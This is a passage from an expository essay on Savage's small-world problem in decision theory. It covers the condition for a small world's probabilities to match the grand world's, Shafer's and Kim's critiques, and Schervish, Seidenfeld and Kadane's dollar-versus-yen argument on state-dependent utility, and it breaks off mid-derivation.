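# Savage's small worlds and the technical critiques of Shafer, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane

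## When a small world agrees with the grand world

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the result of a choice depends on facts she does not know. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived both the probabilities and the values from preferences. He laid down seven postulates and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every result. His theory became a foundation of Bayesian decision theory, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief. The theorist David Kreps called Savage's theory "the crowning glory of choice theory", as quoted in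 Gaifman and Liu (2018), *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*.

Nobody can take every relevant fact into account, so people decide with simplified models, which Savage called small worlds. In the same book, he found that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give probabilities that differ from those of the more detailed "grand world" it simplifies. Glenn Shafer in 1986, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 1990, based critiques of the theory on this problem.

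### States, prizes and acts

A state is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world might be, and the person has no control over which one holds. An event is a set of states. A prize is what the person receives if she chooses a certain act and a certain state holds. Savage called prizes "consequences" and meant the term to cover anything that could matter to her, from money to the approval of friends. An act assigns a prize to every state.

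Savage's example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

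The person decides how finely to describe the states. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) gives the example of someone choosing clothes for tomorrow, who might distinguish only rain from no rain, or might distinguish every degree of temperature and humidity.

A constant act gives the same prize in every state. Savage used constant acts to rank prizes, counting one prize as better than another if the person prefers getting it for certain. His proof requires a constant act for every prize, but Gaifman and Liu point out that he never stated this assumption outright, and they find it hard to believe. For example, a traveller cannot get the prize "arriving by plane at a certain hour" if the airline cancels the flight, yet the assumption requires the traveller to evaluate an act that delivers that prize, or something just as good, even when the flight is cancelled.

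A representation of a person's preferences is a probability P and a utility u such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s is larger than the same sum for g. In Savage's theorem the utility is state-independent, meaning that it gives each prize the same value in every state. The theorem yields a single probability and a utility that is unique once we choose its zero and unit.

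Four of the seven postulates matter here. P1 requires the person to rank acts. Given any two, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and her preferences never run in a circle. Under P2, an independence condition, if two acts give the same prizes outside some event, her preference between them depends only on what they give inside it. Savage led up to P2 with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, and concludes that he should buy it.

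P3 requires the order of prizes to be the same in every state. If a person prefers one prize to another overall, she must still prefer it on learning that some event has occurred, unless she regards that event as virtually impossible. Savage gave the example of a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that there would be no water nearby. Savage kept P3 by denying that owning either article was a proper prize.

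Under P4, a person's preference between bets on two events does not depend on the size of the prize. If she would rather bet a dollar that a brown egg is sound than that a white one is, she must have the same preference when the bet is a penny. Her choice therefore shows which event she thinks is more likely. The other postulates rule out indifference among all prizes (P5), require that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes (P6), and extend the theory to acts with infinitely many prizes (P7).

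### Why Savage needed small worlds

Savage treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan that provides for every contingency, an idea he summed up in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, this approach would require a person to choose one detailed policy for the rest of her life, covering every way the world might turn out. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess this way. Instead, they can isolate a problem small enough to survey completely. He admitted that he had no general criterion for isolating such problems and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

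Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads these remarks as a limit on the whole theory. The postulates require only that decisions be consistent with one another, and a person reaches consistency by checking her snap judgments against everything she might later learn, which she can do only in a small world. Later Bayesians, he complains, kept the postulates and dropped the restriction. This may read too much into Savage's remarks. Savage scorned the idea that anyone could carry out such a plan, but he kept the single lifelong decision as the idealisation behind his argument. In practice, though, the conclusion is much the same, because any real use of the theory happens in a small world, and the resulting probabilities are useful only if the simplification has not distorted them.

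Each state of a small world is a set of grand-world states. If the grand world describes each of a dozen eggs as good or rotten, and the small world describes only the one brown egg, then "the brown egg is rotten" is a single small-world state and a set of 2,048 grand-world states. The marginal probability of a small-world state is the grand-world probability of that set.

The prizes are coarser too, and this causes the difficulty. Savage imagined a man named Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. How much Jones would enjoy each depends on facts that the simplest analysis leaves out. The convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in some warm and scenic place, and he would regret buying either car if an illness in the family left him short of money. Each prize that he treats as certain is therefore an act in the grand world,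 since it has different results in different detailed states. A small-world act also corresponds to a grand-world act, whose result in each detailed state is whatever the prize assigned to the matching coarse state yields there. Savage stipulated that the person ranks small-world acts as she ranks the corresponding grand-world acts.

### The condition for agreement

Number the coarse states and let state i have marginal probability P(i), greater than zero. Write U_i(c) for the conditional expected utility of prize c, that is, its average grand-world utility given that state i holds. An act f that gives prize f(i) in state i then has grand-world expected utility

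sum over i of P(i) × U_i(f(i)).

This formula lets the value of a prize vary with the coarse state. A Savage-style representation needs a single utility u(c) that does not. Suppose that the conditional utilities have the form

U_i(c) = a_i u(c) + b_i, with every a_i positive.

The scaling factor a_i measures how much the differences between prizes matter in state i. The term b_i is a bonus or penalty that the state brings whatever prize the person gets. Putting this into the sum gives

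sum over i of a_i P(i) u(f(i)), plus sum over i of b_i P(i).

The second sum is the same for every act, so it cannot affect the ranking. Nor can dividing the first by a positive number. Divide it by the sum of a_k P(k) over all states k, and what remains is an expected value of u with the weights

Q(i) = a_i P(i) / (sum over k of a_k P(k)).

These weights are positive and add up to one. They are the probabilities that Savage's method assigns to the small world. Savage wrote the same result in terms of two prizes, one better than the other. Q is the share of the better prize's total expected advantage that falls within the event.

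If all the a_i are equal, they cancel, and Q(i) = P(i). In Savage's version of the condition, the expected difference between any two prizes must be the same given any coarse event as it is overall. The b_i may differ by any amount, so a war or an illness can make every prize worse by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

With unequal a_i, only the small world's probabilities are wrong, and it still looks sound from inside. Every a_i is positive, so the prizes keep their order in every state and P3 holds. P4 holds because a person choosing between a bet on state i and a bet on state j compares a_i P(i) with a_j P(j), each multiplied by the same difference in u, so the size of the stakes doesn't affect the choice. The prize utilities are also right. The constant act that gives c has a grand-world expected utility equal to u(c) times a positive constant, plus another constant,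 so u matches the grand world up to scale and origin. Savage found this "somewhat surprising".

If two coarse states have P = 1/2 each and scaling factors 1 and 2, the products a_i P(i) are 1/2 and 1, with sum 3/2, so Q is 1/3 for the first state and 2/3 for the second. Suppose the prizes are nothing, with u = 0, and something good, with u = 1. A bet on the first state then has grand-world expected utility 1/2, and a bet on the second has 1. The person prefers the second bet, although she thinks the two states equally likely, because the prize does her twice as much good in the second state. A second person, who thinks the second state twice as likely as the first and gets the same good from the prize in both, ranks every act in this small world the same way, so no one could tell the two people apart by their preferences within it.

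If the conditional utilities do not follow the linear pattern, a state-independent representation may not exist. Suppose that Jones gives probability 0.6 to staying at home and 0.4 to the holiday. Having no car is worth 0 to him in either state and a sedan is worth 2 in either state, while a convertible is worth 3 at home and 5 on holiday. He ranks the three the same way in both states, so P3 holds. But he would bet on staying at home if the prize were a sedan (1.2 against 0.8) and on the holiday if it were a convertible (2.0 against 1.8), which violates P4. No state-independent utility can represent these preferences, since home would have to be both the likelier state and the less likely one. A model with few states and prizes may allow a slight departure from linearity without such a reversal. P6 rules this out by allowing arbitrarily fine comparisons, which makes the linear pattern necessary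 as well as sufficient for a state-independent representation.

### Savage's unit square

Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates. He called it a real microcosm if, in addition, its probabilities equal the grand world's marginal probabilities and the utilities of its prizes equal their expected utilities in the grand world. P1 and P2 carry over automatically from the grand world, and so does P7 if the small world has finitely many prizes. The other four need checking, but Savage thought that one could satisfy them without overwhelming difficulty by enlarging the small world somewhat. The result is a pseudo-microcosm, and he gave a mathematical example to show that it may not be a real microcosm.

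The grand world is a square with sides of length 1, and its states are the points (x, y), with probability spread uniformly. The small world keeps x and ignores y, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are zero and finitely many positive multiples of one function h, which gives a positive utility at every point. Savage left h general, but this example uses h(x, y) = 1/2 + 2xy. The average of h is 1/2 + x along the line at x, and 1 over the whole square. The prize "m times h" therefore has conditional expected utility m × (1/2 + x). This is the linear pattern again, with m as the prize's utility and a scaling factor that rises from 1/2 at the left edge to 3/2 at the right.

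The event "x is at most 1/2" covers half the square, so its marginal probability is 1/2. Its small-world probability is the integral of 1/2 + x from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Someone whose only prizes were multiples of h would bet against the left half of the square, and would be indifferent between the two sides only if the dividing line were at about x = 0.62.

A small world can agree with the grand world even when its prizes are uncertain. With h = 1/2 + y, for example, the average along every line is 1, so the small world is a real microcosm. The two worlds disagree only if the differences in value between prizes vary with the coarse state. The 1990 critique would trace this to the choice of which prizes to count as constant.

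Savage remarked that agreement in the square "will not at all typically be the case". For actual decisions, he felt that the chance of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was "remote", but he offered no proof. His best support was a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. A thousand dollars, or a car, is worth the same to an ordinary person whichever number is drawn. The draw is statistically independent of everything that gives the prizes their value, and this independence guarantees equal scaling factors. The lottery is a favourable case, though. Jones's convertible is worth more if the holiday goes ahead, so a small world that has the holiday among its states lacks that guarantee.

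Savage also saw that his condition was hard to use. Checking it requires knowing what the prizes are worth in the grand world, which a small world was meant to make unnecessary. He took some comfort that two prizes of different and truly constant value would settle whether the condition holds, because their difference is then the same everywhere. But he doubted that anything real comes close to such a prize, and he called his failure to find a workable test "ground for caution".

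Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, took this dissatisfaction as a reason to drop the comparison. In his models the person suspects that her description is incomplete, so she need not regard a prize and the constant act that seems to deliver it as equally good. Savage's test then no longer applies, but the question behind it also goes unanswered, because without a grand world there are no marginal probabilities to compare with the small world's.

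## Shafer's critique: small worlds are constructed, and refining them can change the answer

When Savage compares small and grand worlds, he assumes that the person already has preferences, which a small world merely summarises. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the American statistician Glenn Shafer argued instead that people construct their preferences and probabilities as they deliberate, along with the small worlds in which they make these judgments.

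### Preferences that depend on the question

By 1986, three decades of experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates. The usual reply was that these violations did not matter, because the postulates are meant to guide people's choices, not describe them. Shafer answered that Savage's argument for the postulates itself relies on assumptions about people that the experiments had refuted. He gave most weight to the finding that the preferences people express are unstable. "They depend on the questions asked", he wrote, in a passage that Kim quotes.

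The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had reported such reversals in 1971, using simple bets. Kim describes a 1999 experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which students compared two job offers. Job A paid $31,500 a year with 15 days of vacation, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. When the students chose between them, 75% picked Job B. The experimenters also asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation just as attractive as Job A. A student who named more than $36,500 implied that she preferred Job A, and by this measure only 25% preferred Job B.

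Kim points out that reversals differ from ordinary biases. A bias is irrational only by some standard of rationality, so a defender of Savage can keep the standard and blame the person. A reversal shows a more basic problem, that the student has no single preference between the two jobs that holds however one asks. The postulates imply that her two answers conflict, but not which one she should give up.

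Bell, Raiffa and Tversky describe people in this position in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. Patients, students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 patients in 100 die during treatment, but 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, none die during treatment and 26 are alive after five years. 61% preferred B when the outcomes were given as numbers of deaths, but only 37% did when the same outcomes were given as numbers of survivors. Most people who noticed their inconsistency wanted to change one of their choices but were not sure which.

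This result partly supports both sides. People seem to want the consistency that Savage thought rational, so the postulates have some authority over them. But consistency alone doesn't determine which judgments they should keep. Bell and colleagues, who reprinted Shafer's article in 1988, concluded that orderly utilities and probabilities "do not really exist", although constructing them as a guide can sometimes be useful.

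### "Purged" and "discovered"

Shafer gave each of Savage's postulates a short label. He called P3 "value can be purged of belief", because it lets a person rank prizes without considering which state is likely to hold. He called P4 "belief can be discovered from preference", because it lets us infer from her choice between two bets which event she thinks is more likely.

The second label is accurate only if the prize benefits the person equally in both events, and Savage had already shown with his unit square that the postulates do not guarantee this. Kim cites Shafer's article for the closely related point that two coherent descriptions of a problem can give different probabilities and utilities even though the preferences stay the same.

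The constructive view also raises a problem with the word "discovered", since nobody can discover a belief that does not yet exist. If the question helps to create the preference, the probability calculated from it depends partly on who asked and how. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) later criticised the theory on similar grounds in *Rationality of Belief*. They argued that a theory which requires only a consistent set of probabilities over a "Grand State Space" cannot describe how people form those probabilities, or tell rational beliefs from irrational ones.

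### The comparison with a gambler

Shafer regarded an expected-utility analysis as "merely an argument". It compares the person's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. He thought a different kind of argument was sometimes better.

A gambler at a fair table knows the possible results, the odds and the stakes before she bets. Someone who gives an investment a 0.6 probability of success is comparing her evidence to a game like this. She judges that her evidence gives her about as much reason to expect success as she would have to expect a winning ticket from a drum in which six tickets out of ten win. Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky, in a 1985 article that Kim quotes, likened this kind of judgment to weighing an object on a pan balance. To make the judgment, a person might ask how often similar cases have turned out well, or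 how she would be willing to bet, or she might imagine what causes the result and ask how those causes tend to behave.

Kim borrows a card puzzle from Shafer that shows how the comparison can fail. John holds two cards from a pack of four: the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades. There are six possible hands, so the probability that he has both aces is 1/6. He says that he has an ace, which rules out one hand and raises the probability to 1/5. Then he says that he has the ace of hearts. If he was answering the question "Do you have the ace of hearts?", three hands remain and the probability rises to 1/3. But he may have been naming the suit of an ace in his hand, and tossing a coin to choose the suit if he had both aces. In that case he would say "hearts" half the time with both aces, and always with the ace of hearts and either deuce. The probability that he has both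 aces is then (1/2)/(1/2 + 1 + 1), which is still 1/5.

A small world that lists only the six hands cannot distinguish these cases. One could add John's possible remarks to the states, but then the person needs probabilities for what John would say and why. Unlike a casino dealer, John follows no set rules about what to reveal, so the person has to decide what to include and what to assume.

Shafer offers no formula for judging when the comparison with a gambler is good enough, but this is a weak objection to his view, since Savage had no formula for choosing a small world either. Once an analysis is finished, Savage could tell a person who accepts the postulates that she must accept the result, while Shafer would consider the result only as convincing as the comparison behind it.

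### Refinement and stability

If people construct small worlds, they need to know whether a more detailed one would have led to a different choice. Kim made this question precise by defining a refinement as a map R from a coarse model to a finer one. As in Savage's comparison of small and grand worlds, R takes each coarse state s to a set R(s) of fine states, each coarse prize c to an act R(c), and each coarse act f to a counterpart R(f). Kim considers only "faithful" refinements, the ones the person herself would arrive at if she thought about the extra detail.

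A model is weakly stable if every faithful refinement preserves the ranking of acts, so that the person prefers f to g in the coarse model exactly when she prefers R(f) to R(g) in the finer one. Strong stability also requires the model's probabilities and utilities to match the marginal probabilities and expected utilities of every such finer model, as Savage required of a real microcosm.

In Kim's example, Carl has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives but not for an expedition to Mount Everest. A friend offers him an investment that would pay for Everest if it succeeds and leave him with no trip if it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the investment succeeds with probability 0.6 and that Everest is worth 10 to Carl, the Maldives 5 and no trip 0. Investing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he prefers it to the Maldives.

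Then Carl reflects that whether he reaches the summit depends on the weather. Reaching it would be worth 10, but going all that way and failing would be worth −2. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, whether or not the investment succeeds.

| Act | Success, good weather (0.3) | Success, bad weather (0.3) | Failure, good weather (0.2) | Failure, bad weather (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
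| Invest | summit: 10 | no summit: −2 | no trip: 0 | no trip: 0 |
| Maldives | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Investing is now worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and Carl prefers the Maldives. The model was not even weakly stable.

This failure differs from the one Savage found. In his unit square, the ranking stays the same and only the probabilities are wrong. Carl's probability of success is 0.6 in both models, but the utility of the Everest trip falls from 10 to 4, which changes the ranking. Savage could reply that Carl misjudged the trip at the start by picturing himself on the summit. If Carl had given it a utility of 4, the simple model would have led to the right choice.

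Kim's two conditions do not guarantee that strong stability implies weak stability, although he says it does. Suppose Carl values the Everest trip at 4 and his alternative is a cheaper holiday worth 3. In the simple model, investing is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so he takes the holiday. Now suppose the investment is in a Himalayan tour company, which does well in good weather. The chance of good weather is 0.7 if the investment succeeds and 0.2 if it fails, so it is still 0.5 overall. Given success, the trip is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so investing is worth 0.6 × 6.4 = 3.84 and Carl should invest. The probability of success is 0.6 and the average value of the trip is 4 in both models, so this refinement meets both conditions but still reverses the ranking. To prevent this, one must also require that the differences in value between prizes be the same in every coarse state, which was Savage's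 condition.

### Is any model stable?

Kim argues that no model simple enough for a person to grasp is stable. He begins with the complete model, which describes everything. Nobody could understand its states and prizes, so nobody has preferences among its acts that could be required to be consistent. Kim compares this to asking people to rank sounds too high for them to hear. Someone who wants Savage's theory to govern all of a person's beliefs and desires therefore needs a smaller model that is stable, meaning that adding detail would not change its answers.

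Kim thinks there is no such model, because any model a person can grasp leaves out something that would change their judgments. Carl might realise that the investment is more likely to succeed in a rising stock market. Thinking about failing on the mountain might make him notice a value he had overlooked, or change how he weighs adventure against success.

The stock market example is weaker than Kim suggests. Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or not, and the investment succeeds with probability 0.8 if it rises and 0.4 if it does not. The overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, just as before. Carl has learned nothing new about the market by thinking about it, so his probability should change only if 0.6 was a poor summary of what he already believed. Kim concedes in a footnote that consistency requires the coarse and detailed figures to match, but does not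 say which should change when they differ. His argument therefore needs the psychological claim that people's rough judgments are always poor summaries of their detailed ones. This is plausible for an expedition to Everest but much less plausible for a small bet on a coin, and Kim himself says that someone making such a bet need not consider the coin's colour.

A change in utilities also need not change the choice. If Carl's chance of reaching the summit is q, the Everest trip is worth 12q − 2, and investing is worth 0.6 times that. Investing is therefore worth more than 5 whenever q is above about 0.86. With q = 0.9, the trip's utility falls from 10 to 8.8, so strong stability fails, but Carl still invests. Kim's argument is more convincing against strong stability than against the stability of a particular choice. It also shows that nobody can check a model against every possible refinement,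 since that would require all the detail the model was meant to leave out.

Kim's own solution is to make stability relative to a goal. A runner who wants to finish a marathon without lasting injury can rank finishing in pain above stopping in good health, without considering what else might follow from either. Similarly, a person can adopt assumptions about her evidence, such as that John chose at random which card to mention, and ignore possibilities outside them. This fits Shafer's constructive approach, and it probably describes how people make many decisions. But the model is stable only because the runner has set other considerations aside, and she may regret her choice if she later finds that she cares about one of them.

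### Rules for changing one's mind

Another approach is to let probabilities and utilities change, but only in an orderly way. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, models a person who can have different lists of states and prizes in different contexts. From six axioms based on Savage's, Dietrich proves that this person maximises expected utility in each context and follows three rules when moving between contexts. First, prizes listed in both contexts keep the same utilities, up to scale and origin. Second, events described in the same way in both contexts keep their relative probabilities. Third, enough probabilities, which Dietrich interprets as objective risks, never change.

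These rules allow Carl's reversal. The Maldives and "no trip" appear on both of his lists, so the first rule applies to them. "Everest trip" is only on the first list, and the rules do not tie its utility of 10 to the utilities of the two prizes that replace it. The rules even allow a coarse prize to be worth more than the best of its parts. Similarly, they do not tie the probability of a coarse event to the probabilities of its parts. In one of Dietrich's examples, a person thinks a war between two countries is likely, but when she divides it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, she finds both implausible and decides that war is unlikely.

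Dietrich also defines a stricter "classical" standard, which requires the utility of a coarse prize to be a weighted average of the utilities of its parts. By that measure, Carl's original 10 was a mistake unless he was certain of reaching the summit. But Dietrich questions whether anyone could meet this standard, because a person who can work out the average seems to already have the detailed prizes in mind.

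His theorem weakens Kim's case in one respect, because it shows that a person whose models are all unstable can still follow Savage's theory within each model and move between them by consistent rules. But the theorem is no reason to trust the coarse model's answer, since those rules permit the same change that made Carl's first choice look wrong.

### Correlations between small worlds

The tour company misled Carl because his investment was correlated with something that his model left out. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, showed that such correlations can distort preferences. Even if a person satisfies Savage's postulates when she models every uncertainty, the postulates require her to maximise expected utility within a small world only if its lotteries are statistically independent of those in her other small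 worlds.

Suppose a shopkeeper's utility is the square root of her total money, and her shop is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing. One bet pays her 100 if the shop earns nothing, which guarantees a total of 100 and a utility of 10. Another pays her 100 if the shop earns 100, which leaves her with either 200 or nothing and an expected utility of about 7.1. In a small world that omits the shop, both bets are an even chance of 100, so maximising expected utility would leave her indifferent between them. When the shop's earnings are included, she prefers the first.

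Adding the shop's earnings to the states would separate the two bets, but it would not give her a single utility for prize money. A prize of 50 gives her 71% of the benefit of a prize of 100 when the shop earns nothing, but only 54% when it does well. A state-independent utility would require this percentage to be the same in both cases.

Bordley and Hazen found that allowing for correlations gives a more general, nonlinear rule for ranking lotteries. Its special cases include several models proposed as alternatives to expected utility. In Chew's weighted utility model, the weight of each result depends on the prize as well as its probability. Bell's model adds elation or disappointment, and Allais's uses the average and variance of the results.

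Savage's defenders can use this result against some of the experimental evidence. A subject who seems to violate the postulates in the laboratory may be satisfying them in a larger model that includes risks the experimenter did not ask about. But this does not explain why students reversed their preferences between the two jobs. The offers and their connections to the rest of the students' lives were the same both times, and only the question had changed.

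## Why the probability depends on which prizes count as constant

The students who reversed their preferences between two jobs had no settled ranking from which to derive a probability. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that even a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of acts yields a single probability only after someone has decided which prizes are worth the same in every state.

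### One ranking, many probabilities

Start with a probability p and a utility that may vary with the state, so that prize c is worth U_i(c) in state i. An act f has expected utility

sum over i of p_i × U_i(f(i)).

Now choose any other probability q that is zero in the same states as p, and in the remaining states define a new utility

V_i(c) = p_i U_i(c) / q_i.

In each of those states q_i × V_i(c) equals p_i × U_i(c), because q_i cancels. Every term of the sum stays the same, so q and V rank all acts as p and U do. Doubling the probability of a state has the same effect on a person's choices as doubling how much prizes matter to her there.

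Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He knows the procedure well and thinks the two results equally likely. If she dies, he will enjoy money half as much. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but because of this difference, Savage's method gives her a 2/3 chance of survival. If she consulted his bets before agreeing to the operation, she would think him more optimistic than he is.

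None of this refutes Savage's uniqueness theorem, by which only one probability goes with a state-independent utility. If U is state-independent, V is too only if p_i/q_i is the same in every state. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so q must then equal p. For Mr. Smith, 2/3 and 1/3 are the only probabilities that go with a state-independent utility, one that values a sum x at 3x/4 whether his wife lives or dies. He does not value money that way, however. The postulates guarantee that some state-independent utility fits his preferences, but not that it is his own. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) counts preferences as state-independent only if a state-independent representation exists and is the person's actual one.

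Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, with finitely many states, one could attribute the same probabilities, such as equal chances for all states, to everyone who satisfies the postulates. All differences in their behaviour would then count as differences in utility.

He also corrects a detail in Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who required q to have the same null states (those with probability zero) as p. A person may be indifferent to what she receives in a state because she thinks the state impossible or because nothing she could receive there would matter to her. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely as not to die, but would be so devastated by her death that money would mean nothing to him. Savage's method would then give her death probability zero. We can therefore infer from a person's preferences that a state has positive probability only if she cares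 which prize she gets in it.

Reweighting preserves more about utilities than about probabilities. Baccelli notes that within any state where prizes matter, V ranks both the prizes and the differences between them as U does. If the step from 50 to 100 means more to someone than the step from 100 to 150, it still does after reweighting. But her preferences don't determine whether a given step does her more good in one state than in another. Economists face the same obstacle when they try to compare how much good a dollar does two different people.

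A person's preferences can satisfy Savage's postulates even if she believes that her choices influence the state. Suppose a manager accepts a bonus that pays only if profits are high. She believes that her effort will raise the chance of high profits from 1/2 to 3/4, and she dislikes the effort as much as losing a quarter of the bonus's value. If the full bonus has value 1, the offer is worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to her, the same as if she could not affect profits and the chance were 1/2. If the benefits and burdens of effort cancel like this for every act, her preferences satisfy the postulates.

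### Dollars and yen

Adopting a convention does not always settle what a person's probability is. One convention defines it as the probability that goes with a state-independent utility, if such a utility fits her preferences. In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave an example in which this convention gives the same person two different probabilities.

A person considers bets on an exchange rate, which will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. Once the rate is known, she can change money at that rate. Her utility is proportional to the amount of money she receives. Savage, using an argument of Daniel Bernoulli's, explained that this is a reasonable approximation for small bets because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small enough range.

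She is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of the three rates and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must assign each rate probability 1/3.

In yen, the same bets pay 100, 125 and 150. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her indifference means that

100 × q(100) = 125 × q(125) = 150 × q(150).

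The probabilities must therefore be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.02467, gives the last column of the table.

| Exchange rate | One yen in dollars | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 0.0100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 yen | 0.0080 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 yen | 0.0067 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

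The two descriptions rank all acts in the same order. If an act pays x_i dollars in state i, its expected value in dollars is one third of the sum of the x_i. To find its expected value in yen, we multiply each x_i by the exchange rate and the yen probability for state i, then add the results. The exchange rate times the yen probability is 40.54 in all three states, so the expected value in yen is 40.54 times the sum of the x_i, or 121.62 times the expected value in dollars.

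That number is also the rate at which she would exchange a sure dollar for sure yen before learning the state. Under the dollar probabilities, a sure yen is worth the average of 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150 dollars, or 0.008222, so a sure dollar is worth 1/0.008222 = 121.62 yen. Under the yen probabilities, a sure dollar is worth 0.4054 × 100 + 0.3243 × 125 + 0.2703 × 150 = 121.62 yen. Weighting the three rates equally gives 125 yen, but that calculation combines dollar probabilities with yen values, so it does not describe her preferences in either currency.

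Each currency gives a state-independent utility and, by Savage's theorem, a unique probability. Which acts are constant depends on the currency. "One dollar whatever happens" is a constant act if the prizes are dollars, but not if they are yen, since it pays 100, 125 or 150 yen depending on the state. The two currencies cannot both be constant in value, because their exchange rate varies from state to state.

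Possibly neither the dollar nor the yen is constant in value. The exchange rate might move because the dollar has weakened, because the yen has strengthened, or both. Someone could instead use a basket of one dollar and 100 yen as her unit, which is worth $2.00, $1.80 or $1.67 depending on the rate. The three states then have probabilities of about 0.366, 0.329 and 0.305. In general, the probability of each state is proportional to its dollar probability times the dollar value of the unit in that state. A suitable choice of unit can therefore produce any set of positive probabilities.

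New information will not settle the matter either. If she learns that the rate will not be 125, the dollar description gives the two remaining rates a probability of 1/2 each, and the yen description gives 0.6 to a rate of 100 and 0.4 to a rate of 150. Both results come from the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and the two descriptions still rank all bets the same way.

### What a yen bet measures

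The difference matters to anyone who uses bets to find out what another person believes. Suppose a bank wants to know how likely someone thinks it is that the rate will be 150. Suppose also that dollars are constant in value for her, so she thinks the chance is 1/3. The bank asks how much she would pay for a bet that returns 1,000 yen if the rate is 150.

At 150 yen to the dollar, 1,000 yen is worth $6.67, so the bet is worth a third of that to her, or $2.22. A sure 1,000 yen is worth $8.22 to her. She will therefore pay up to 2.22/8.22 of 1,000 yen, about 270 yen, and the bank will record a probability of 0.27. She has been honest and consistent, and the bank's arithmetic is correct. The price understates her belief because the bet pays only when the yen is weak, while she pays the price at every rate, including those at which the yen is worth more.

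She could not help the bank by using 1/3 in both currencies. She would then be willing to give up 300 yen if the rate is 100 in return for 300 yen if the rate is 150. She would also be willing to give up two dollars if the rate is 150 in return for two dollars if the rate is 100. At a rate of 150, the two exchanges cancel out because 300 yen is worth two dollars. At 125, nothing changes hands. At 100, she hands over the equivalent of three dollars and receives two. Together the exchanges expose her to a possible loss with no possible gain, so consistency requires her to bet at different odds in the two currencies.

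If the bank knew that she gave each state a probability of 1/3, it could divide the yen probabilities by 1/3 to get 1.22, 0.97 and 0.81, the relative values of a yen to her in the three states. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses this relationship to work out a person's actual utility once her actual belief is known from other evidence. The other evidence is needed because preferences among bets give only the product of belief and utility.

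The example depends on the shape of her utility. If it is the square root of the number of dollars, yen also have a state-independent utility, but the probabilities are 0.369, 0.330 and 0.301, closer to 1/3 than before. With a logarithmic utility the disagreement disappears, because changing currency only adds or subtracts a constant in each state, and Savage's condition allows that. If her utility for x dollars is 1 − e^(−x), yen have no state-independent utility, because her bets in yen would violate P4.

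In that last case the convention does choose dollars over yen, but one could still define an artificial currency whose unit pays, in each state, however many dollars would produce a chosen amount of utility there. At least for moderate sums, this currency would have a state-independent utility and lead to its own probability. Most people would find it strange to treat this currency as constant, and they would probably be right, but their reason would come from what they know about money and its uses. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes the attribution of state-independent utilities as "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", which seems correct as far as preferences among acts are concerned.

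### The unit square again

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane thought that Savage's puzzle about small worlds was another case in which the probability depends on which prizes count as constant. In the unit square example, taking h(x, y) = 1/2 + 2xy gave the left half a probability of 3/8 instead of 1/2. Savage was comparing a small world whose constants are multiples of h with a grand world that has different constants. They proposed treating multiples of h as constant in the grand world as well.

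To do this, divide every grand-world act f by h. The quotient f/h measures what the act gives at each point in units of h, just as one might restate a sum of dollars in yen. The expected utility of f can then be written as

integral of f = integral of (f/h) × h.

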